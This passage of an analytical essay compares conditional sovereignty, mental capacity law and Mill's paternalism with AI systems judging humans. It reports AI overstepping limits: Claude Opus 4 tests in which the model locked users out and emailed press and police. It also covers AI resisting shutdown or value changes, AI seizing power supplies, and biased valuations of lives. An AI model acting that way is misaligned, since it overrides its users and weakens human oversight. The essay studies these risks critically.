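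These judgments show the Act's method at its best, with a court, lawyers and time to listen, all of which most assessments lack. In 2012 several professionals agreed that an 82-year-old woman with dementia lacked the capacity to decide whether to leave her nursing home for her own bungalow. The judge disagreed. He thought they had not given her enough detail about the help she could have at home, and he warned that professionals who want to protect someone may be drawn towards finding that the person lacks capacity. A House of Lords committee reported in 2014 that assessments were often poor or did not happen at all, and blamed paternalism in hospitals and fear of risk in social care.

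A doctor seldom questions the capacity of a patient who agrees with her. If disagreement prompts the test of capacity, patients who refuse advice for their own reasons may lose the authority to decide, while those who accept it without understanding it will keep theirs. This bias resembles that of a state that demands less evidence when it has an interest in the outcome, though the doctor's motive is usually kinder.

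Some guardians also benefit financially. A California court put the singer Britney Spears under a conservatorship in 2008 and ended it only in 2021. For most of that time her father controlled her money and drew a salary from it, while she released albums and performed for years in Las Vegas. She may well have needed help in 2008, but it is hard to believe that someone who could do all that work was unfit for thirteen years to choose her own lawyer or manage any of her income.

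### The rejection of the test

Article 12 of the UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities, which the General Assembly adopted in 2006, provides that disabled people "enjoy legal capacity on an equal basis with others in all aspects of life". Legal capacity means holding rights and being able to exercise them, for instance by signing a lease or refusing an operation. It also requires states to provide support, along with safeguards that respect the person's "rights, will and preferences".

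In 2014 the committee that monitors the convention published General Comment No. 1, which rejects every test that removes legal capacity because of a disability. This includes tests based on a diagnosis, on the supposed foolishness of a decision, and on decision-making ability, like the English one. The committee objected to tests of ability because states apply them in a way that discriminates against disabled people, and because using them presumes that the inner workings of the human mind can be accurately assessed. The second objection is close to Carter's opacity respect, but the committee sets no minimum below which officials may assess a person's abilities.

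The committee wants states to replace guardianship with supported decision-making. Since 2000, for example, adults in the Canadian province of British Columbia have been able to appoint someone they trust to help with medical care and routine finances, even if they could not make an ordinary contract. Relevant factors under the law are whether they can show approval or disapproval and whether they trust the helper. If serious efforts fail to establish what a person wants, the committee wants others to act on the "best interpretation" of her will and preferences instead of her best interests.

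The committee is right that much apparent incapacity comes from poor explanations or a lack of help. Its position is weakest where support has been tried and a decision cannot wait. A man with severe hypoglycaemia may fight off the paramedic whose injection would save him. A woman in a manic episode may give away the house she has long wanted to leave to her children. Her will and her present preference conflict, and somebody has to decide which to follow. In 2015 Melvyn Freeman and colleagues argued in *The Lancet Psychiatry* that the committee's reading would damage other rights of people with mental illness, including their rights to health and life.

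"Best interpretation" also requires an interpreter. When a woman has been unconscious since an accident, the interpreter is making the decision, whatever the law calls it. The change still matters because he has to ask what she would have wanted, not what he thinks is good for her. But she needs much the same safeguards against him as she would against a guardian.

Many governments have not accepted the committee's reading, which does not bind them. When Australia ratified the convention, it declared that it understood Article 12 to allow others to decide for a disabled person as a last resort. In 2017 the European Court of Human Rights upheld a Finnish decision that stopped a man with an intellectual disability from moving to a remote northern village to live with his former foster parents. Peru in 2018 and Colombia in 2019 moved much closer to the committee's view by largely abolishing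 guardianship for disabled adults. Research on supported decision-making still consists mostly of small projects, which suggest that people gain confidence but provide little evidence about fraud by helpers or about people with the most severe impairments.

The General Assembly had done something similar in 1960, when it dropped the readiness test for colonies. In both cases a long record of abuse made it reasonable to distrust the assessors. But colonies had people who were able and willing to govern them, whereas a few adults cannot make a particular decision even with excellent help. For these adults the English method is more honest, provided the assessor must show what support failed and the person can get a quick, independent review. For everyone else, the support the committee demands should come first, as the Act already requires on paper.

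### Mill's barbarians

John Stuart Mill gave the best-known argument against ruling competent adults for their own good. In *On Liberty* (1859) he held that society may use force against a person only to prevent harm to others. He did not extend this protection to children or to what he called backward states of society, whose peoples he likened to children. He wrote that despotism was a legitimate way to govern barbarians, "provided the end be their improvement" and the means achieved it.

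Mill made the same exception for states in *A Few Words on Non-Intervention*, published that year. He argued that civilised nations should generally stay out of each other's political struggles, because people who have not won their own freedom are unlikely to keep it. He did not extend this protection to barbarians, because he thought they would not follow the rules in return and were likely to benefit from foreign conquest. His distinction between civilised and barbarian peoples was an early version of the standard of civilisation.

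Mill had worked for 35 years, until 1858, for the East India Company, which governed much of India. In the essay he defended Britain's 1856 annexation of Oudh, a kingdom in northern India. He argued that British protection had kept its bad rulers in power, so Britain was responsible for the misrule and had a duty to end it. This argument had some merit, but soldiers and landowners in Oudh joined the revolt of 1857 in large numbers, and Mill still did not treat their opinion of British rule as evidence about whether it benefited them, because on his theory they were not yet competent to judge.

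The law frees a child from her parents' authority at a fixed age, whether or not they approve. Mill set no comparable point at which a people became entitled to govern itself, and the only judge he named was the government that ruled them. He also judged each people as a whole, so an Indian lawyer or administrator lost his claim to self-government because of what Mill believed about Indian society. The Mental Capacity Act avoids this mistake by requiring a separate assessment for each person and each decision.

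Tests of individuals can go wrong in the same way if the assessor wants people to fail. From the 1890s, white registrars in Mississippi could ask would-be voters to read or interpret a section of the state constitution, and they decided whether the answer was good enough. They failed Black applicants, including teachers, and passed white ones who could barely read. Lawsuits against particular registrars achieved little, so in 1965 Congress suspended such tests in Mississippi and other places with a record of discrimination. Five years later it extended the suspension to the whole country.

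## Humans judged by AI systems

Congress could suspend Mississippi's literacy tests because the registrars who ran them were subject to its laws. If AI systems more capable than people ever judged people, there might be no higher authority to suspend their tests. A system might test whether an individual manages her money or health well enough to be left alone, or whether a government protects its citizens. Banks and welfare offices already use software to score people, but a human institution decides what follows from the score. The case would be harder if AI systems had enough power to act on their own findings.

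Writers on AI have mostly approached the case of humans judged by AI systems through law, trade and economics, not through the history of conditional sovereignty. They have therefore not compared it to Ethiopia, Chad or Bosnia, and nobody has tested those analogies.

### What could protect people who are outclassed

In *Prefer Law to Values* (2009), the economist Robin Hanson reports asking his students what sort of robots they would want in future. Most seemed to want weak and stupid ones that were easy to kill. Hanson thought this was misguided, and compared living among superior robots to choosing a country to retire in. A retired person has few skills to sell, so she looks for low prices, good company and neighbours who obey the law, even if they don't share her values. If robots respected property, people's savings would buy them a comfortable place in a very rich world.

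Nobody has to pass a test of competence under this arrangement. But it depends on robots using the same law with humans as they use among themselves, so that robbing humans would weaken a law that robots also need. In the nineteenth century, European states applied one set of rules to each other and another to Japan and China, and their own legal order survived. Hanson could reply that robots would vary in ability, so the weaker ones would have reason to fear any rule that let the strong rob the weak. That would help humans less if even the weakest robots were far more capable than humans.

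In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026), the lawyer Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein look to trade for protection. They start from present law, which treats AI systems as property. A company will want to shut down or retrain a system whose goals differ from its own, and a system that pursues those goals will have reason to resist. In their model, if only one side attacks, it gets 5,000 and the other gets nothing. If both attack, each gets 1,000. If both hold back, they have 6,000 between them, but each would still do better by attacking.

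One proposed way to keep peace between humans and AI systems is to let the AI systems make contracts, own property and sue for damage. Each side can then earn 3 from a small trade and keep trading. Peace becomes more profitable than a successful attack, which would earn 5,000, once the two sides have traded 1,667 times.

The model leaves out discounting, the lower value people place on later gains. Salib and Goldstein are too optimistic in saying that adding it would generally just mean more rounds. If each round is worth a fraction *d* of the one before, endless trade is worth 3/(1 − *d*), which exceeds 5,000 only if *d* is above 0.9994. A one-in-a-thousand chance after each round that trade will stop likewise cuts the expected value of trade to 3,000. The figures are only illustrations, and rounds could be very short, but trade still protects people poorly if either side can foresee its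 end.

It would end if humans had nothing left to sell. Salib and Goldstein think this could take a long time, even if AI systems become better than people at every job. A system short of computer chips might pay people to maintain its servers, because people don't run on chips and the system could use its chips for more valuable work. But a system short of energy would compete with people for it, and Salib and Goldstein accept that it would have a strong incentive to seize the power supply and let people starve. People could also sell land or other resources, but only once, and they would then be in a similar position to Chad's foreign partners after they had built the pipeline.

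Even when trade is profitable, the model has a second stable outcome, in which each side attacks because it expects the other to attack. Salib and Goldstein therefore treat private law rights as a foundation for peace but not a guarantee of it. They would also deny AI systems a general right to privacy, to copy themselves or to improve themselves, because any of these rights could upset the balance of power.

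*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) argues that people could also lose influence through ordinary economic and political incentives, without a sudden advance in AI or a hostile system. Governments now depend on people to work, pay taxes and serve as soldiers. As machines take over these roles, governments have less reason to listen to citizens, much as the oil-rich rulers Krasner describes could ignore their taxpayers. People would then lose influence for failing to be useful, a condition no one had announced, and they would have no assessor to appeal to.

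*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises such gradual accounts for their shared assumption that AI progress continues uninterrupted while people lose power. The assumption is fair to question, since a society in serious disorder might stop building data centres. But the disorder would have to come while people could still change course.

A fair-minded AI system might also reduce people's share of resources even if it found no fault with them. *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2020) considers artificial minds with superhumanly strong claims to resources and influence. According to *Summary of 'Sharing the World With Digital Minds'*, such minds might turn resources into well-being far more efficiently than humans do, and become much more numerous. An assessor that only added up well-being would then give them nearly everything.

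This threat differs from the higher moral status that McMahan imagined because it could arise even if equal interests counted equally. It is also easier to address through compromise. If digital minds made the economy 100,000 times larger, humans with 0.01 percent of it would have ten times what they have now. They would still need a way to keep that share, which the argument from efficiency does not provide.

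### How language models value lives

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, give some evidence of how AI systems might weigh people against each other. *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025) made 23 models choose between pairs drawn from 500 possible outcomes. It presented each pair in both orders and fitted a score, or utility, to every outcome. Larger models chose more consistently. In the largest, fewer than 1 percent of sampled sets of three outcomes showed circular preferences, with A preferred to B, B to C and C to A.

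The researchers then varied the number and nationality of the lives at stake. They concluded that GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. It also appeared to value its own well-being above that of a middle-class American. When asked directly, it might deny preferring one country's people to another's.

The researchers calculated these ratios and did not ask GPT-4o directly how many Americans it would give up. For each nationality they fitted a curve, *a* ln(*N*) + *b*, where *N* is the number of lives. Roughly, *b* measures how far the model favours the group, and *a* measures how strongly its choices respond to the number of lives. If two groups have the same *a* and their values of *b* differ by 0.46, the exchange rate between them is e^(0.46/*a*), which is about 1.6 to one if *a* is 1, but 10 to one if *a* is 0.2. A large ratio can therefore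 come from a strong bias, or from a mild bias in a model whose choices depend little on the number of lives.

Later tests weakened the finding further. When GPT-4o could choose a neutral answer, it consistently valued lives equally regardless of nationality. Rewording the question made its preferences between nationalities much weaker, and letting it reason before answering brought the ratios much closer to one.

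*LLMs Contain Multitudes* (Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on more than 1.2 million choices, setting the same questions inside different tasks, such as writing a news article, a school essay or a Reddit post. The models' broad ranking of outcomes stayed the same across tasks, but the rates at which they traded one outcome for another, including lives in different regions, shifted by a median factor of 2.47. In a separate test on 15 countries, all five models leaned more towards poorer countries when writing a video script and more towards richer ones when the question came without a task.

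So GPT-4o probably did not have a settled view that Americans matter less. But instability is also a serious fault in an assessor. A model that ranked a person low in a news article might have ranked her higher in a school essay, and she would have no way of knowing.

Some of the bias seems to have lasted into newer models. *LLM Exchange Rates, Updated*, a rerun by the blogger Arctotherium using a similar method, found only one model that treated people roughly equally across race and sex, xAI's Grok 4 Fast. Arctotherium suspected that its developer had intended this. The rerun has the same weaknesses as the original method.

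A preference that a model states in a questionnaire may not affect what it does elsewhere. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, gave seven models writing tasks and told them that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if their work won a competition. The model had ranked some of these outcomes high, such as saving people of a favoured nationality, and others low. Other models judged the work without knowing which outcome it was written for, and they chose the work done for the favoured outcome 51.2 percent of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. The models were capable of better work, since what they wrote after a plea to try hard won 76.8 percent of comparisons.

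This is good evidence that the rankings are not hidden goals, at least in these tasks. It is less reassuring about AI systems as assessors, because the rankings appear in forced choices, such as when an official asks a model which of two applicants should get a kidney.

The Center for AI Safety's *CAIS AI Values Dashboard* asks newer models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, to compare countries in ways that come close to a test of their governments. The models must choose which of two countries they trust more to be a force for good, and which country's growing influence they would welcome more. The scores exclude refusals, which makes sense if the aim is a ranking. But an assessor may be right to refuse to rank countries, much as Carter thinks officials should refuse to rank citizens.

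An AI system might instead try to serve people by their own standards, as the UN disability committee wants human supporters to do. It would then have to estimate what each person wants. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (Ford, Bahk and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such estimates are consistent with one another. If a model estimates that someone would pay $50 for one item and $30 for another, it should also estimate that she would be indifferent between the first item and the second plus $20. The estimates were so inconsistent that no single utility function could represent them faithfully. Real people are inconsistent too, but a guardian would interpret a person's will poorly if its answer depended on how somebody phrased the question.

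### When a model suspects its user

In May 2025 Anthropic published a system card, a report on a model's abilities and risks, for its AI model Claude Opus 4. A passage quoted by the programmer Simon Willison describes tests in which users were doing something egregiously wrong. When testers gave Claude control of a computer and an instruction such as "take initiative", Claude frequently locked the users out of systems or sent mass emails to journalists and the police.

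The model needed unusual tools and instructions to do this, so the tests show little about ordinary use, but in them the model detected a violation, judged it and imposed a penalty with no one else involved. Anthropic thought such intervention might be right in principle. VentureBeat's *Anthropic faces backlash to Claude 4 Opus behavior that contacts authorities, press* quotes the company's warning that the model could misfire if users gave it incomplete or misleading information. An employee could frame a rival by planting a few false documents, just as rebels can provoke or stage an atrocity to draw foreign airstrikes.

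In *Why Do Language Model Agents Whistleblow?* (2025), Kushal Agrawal and colleagues tested models from different developers on staged cases of misconduct. The models varied greatly in how often they reported it to outsiders. They reported more often when their instructions told them to act morally, and less often when they had a complicated task to finish or a clear alternative to reporting, such as a set workflow. Whether a model reported an offence therefore depended on more than how serious it was.

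The constitution that Anthropic published for its Claude models in January 2026 tells them to respect a user's right to make decisions about her own life. If she wants to do something legal that endangers only herself, Claude may voice concern but should generally favour her autonomy. The document accepts that reporting severe misconduct to outsiders could be right in principle once other options have run out. For now, it tells Claude to basically rule out unauthorised reporting, because Claude's judgement is not yet good enough and mistakes would do serious harm. It also forbids Claude from ever helping to disempower humanity.

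OpenAI's equivalent, the Model Spec, takes a similar position. The late 2025 revision says models should not appoint themselves enforcers of law or morality. It also commits OpenAI to keeping humanity in control of how AI is used, and to not letting its models be used to undermine human autonomy.

These rules resemble the non-intervention rule of 1945. Anthropic's reason for its version also resembles the best argument for the 1945 rule, which is that nobody can yet trust the assessor. But Anthropic's rule is explicitly provisional. If Anthropic decides that Claude's judgement has improved, it can allow Claude to intervene, and it does not have to consult the people Claude would judge.

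Under Anthropic's constitution, Claude should refuse to help anyone seize power illegitimately, and should consider whether power comes from a fair process, answers to courts or voters, and operates openly. Claude therefore already has to form a view of a government before deciding whether to help it. The only penalty is a refusal, which is closer to a lender turning down a loan than to an invasion. That comparison no longer holds once a government can't function without the AI system.

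Publishing a rule also does not guarantee that an AI system will follow it. In the tests, Claude Opus 4 acted in ways that its developer advised customers to be careful about encouraging. Trhlik and colleagues found that judgements stable in one setting can change in another.

### Four systems and a failing ministry

Suppose an elected government uses four AI systems, built by rival companies, to help run its hospitals, tax office and water supply. All four conclude that the water ministry's incompetence is causing 20,000 avoidable deaths a year. The minister disagrees, but the systems are right, and the ministry has committed no crime.

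Under Deng's theory of sovereignty as responsibility, the government owes its people safe water and must answer to outsiders if it fails to provide it. The systems could publish their evidence and offer a plan for repairs. The government could hardly object that these deaths don't concern the systems, since it has accepted their help in its hospitals. But Deng wanted outside pressure for people who could not hold their own rulers to account, and these citizens can vote. His argument is stronger if most of the dead belong to a minority that the voters ignore. In Deng and Ngalueth's later version, every authority has duties in proportion to its power, so the systems would also have to answer for the water supply they help run.

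The Responsibility to Protect would allow no coercion, because mismanaging water is not one of the four crimes it covers. The 2001 commission's test was looser and might have covered a case with this many deaths. If the government were instead poisoning a minority's wells on purpose, the Security Council would still have to decide whether to use force, and the AI systems could only supply evidence. An AI system that disabled the army's computers on its own authority would be acting without the Council's approval, as NATO did in Kosovo in 1999, but it would have no voters to restrain it.

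Conditional recognition could still apply in another form, even though other states already recognise this one. Instead of withholding recognition, the systems could reject payments that the minister had approved, or take instructions from regional councils instead of the minister. The country would keep its seat at the United Nations, but its government would lose the ability to govern. Under earned sovereignty, the ministry would get its powers back in stages as it met targets. Kosovo's problem would then return in a worse form, because the systems would help to run the services on which they were grading the ministry.

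Under shared sovereignty, the government could sign a contract requiring both an official and an AI system to approve spending on water, as Liberia did with foreign controllers. This is the most attractive of the arrangements, as long as the ministry could run the water supply without the AI systems. If the systems had already replaced the ministry's engineers, refusing the contract might cut off the water, so the government's signature would be weak evidence of consent. Parliament would also need the power to end the contract and enough trained people to make a threat to end it believable.

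Neotrusteeship would put the systems in charge of the ministry until the water was safe. They might save all 20,000 people a year, and a defender of self-government should admit that this is a very strong reason against leaving a bad ministry in charge. Many citizens would accept the arrangement, but they would be wise to ask first who would decide when the ministry was ready to take over again. If the four systems decided, the citizens would be in much the same position as Bosnians under the High Representative.

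In this case, the doctrines justify publicity, help and perhaps a contract that parliament can cancel. Only neotrusteeship would let the AI systems take over the ministry, but it was designed for countries where the state had collapsed, and here voters can remove the minister at the next election.

### Where the comparison breaks down

Weak states can become stronger, as Timor-Leste did. If AI systems keep improving, humans may never catch up with them, so a condition that a state could eventually meet might exclude humans permanently.

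A relative standard, such as governing as well as an AI system would, is hopeless for people who are falling further behind. A fixed standard, such as holding fair elections and keeping the water safe, doesn't rise as AI systems become more capable. The Mental Capacity Act uses a fixed standard, under which a patient must be able to understand and weigh a decision but need not decide as well as her doctor would. Fixed standards can still become harder to meet, as Wikler warned. For example, people would struggle to keep the water safe if AI systems redesigned the water network until no human engineer understood it.

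Fearon and Laitin's trustees wanted to leave because staying was costly. Keeping an AI system in a ministry it already runs might cost little extra, no voters at home would be pressing it to leave, and its developer might earn fees for every year it stayed. This would remove the main pressure that ended earlier trusteeships, although it would not give the system itself a reason to stay.

People can replace that pressure with a deadline, such as the date when the Security Council's authorization for Gaza's Board of Peace expires. But a deadline is useless if nobody else can do the work by then. The ministry would have to keep training engineers and regularly let them run the network without help. This would cost money and sometimes produce worse water, so a government trying to cut spending would be tempted to stop.

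The comparison with states is also too pessimistic in one respect. A government can lose authority without its people losing protection. The UN, for example, took over East Timor's government partly to protect the Timorese. An AI system could likewise overrule a water ministry while valuing every citizen's life equally. Losing control of a ministry would still be a political loss, but a much smaller one than losing the presumption against being killed or experimented on.

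These losses could occur together if the same system judged both governments and individuals. A system that had learned to discount a badly governed population's choices might start to discount their interests too, as Mill did when he ignored what the people of Oudh thought of British rule. The exchange-rate studies tested how models value lives, not how they judge governments. Their results don't show that models would mistreat anyone, but they are a good reason to make equal protection a separate rule, so that people's protection doesn't depend on how the system rates their government.

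Humans can also shape their assessor before it has power, an advantage that weak states never had. Ethiopia, for example, could not choose Mussolini's values. In a trial, Mazeika and colleagues retrained a model to match the preferences of a citizen assembly, a group chosen to represent the public. The retraining reduced the model's political bias, even in situations outside the training. However, the assembly was simulated from American census data, so no actual citizens deliberated and no other country was represented.

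The same study found that larger models were more opposed, in their stated choices, to having their values changed in future. Mazeika and colleagues stress that this does not show models resisting changes in practice. But it does suggest that early choices about models' values could matter a great deal. A handful of companies now make those choices and can revise them, so for some time a harsh verdict from an AI system may be the verdict of the company that trained it or the government that bought it. People in a poor country with no AI industry would have little more say over that verdict than their grandparents had over the standard of civilisation.

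Several rival AI systems might restrain one another. One could expose another's mistakes or protect a government from its control. How much this helps depends on how independent the systems are. Suppose each of four systems wrongly condemns a competent ministry 10 percent of the time. All four will condemn it together in one case in 10,000 if their errors are independent, but in one case in ten if a shared flaw causes all their errors. With a shared flaw, their agreement will look like much stronger evidence than it is.

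Mazeika and colleagues found that models' values became more alike as the models grew more capable, probably because developers train them on much of the same text. If that trend continues, agreement between systems will be weaker evidence than it appears, and rivals may apply the same test for the same bad reasons. Developers could reduce this risk by using different data and methods, and governments could require human investigators to check the facts before anyone acts on a shared finding.

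AI systems that disagreed about the ministry might still cooperate against it if they gained enough from each other, as Britain and France were ready to cooperate with Italy at Ethiopia's expense.
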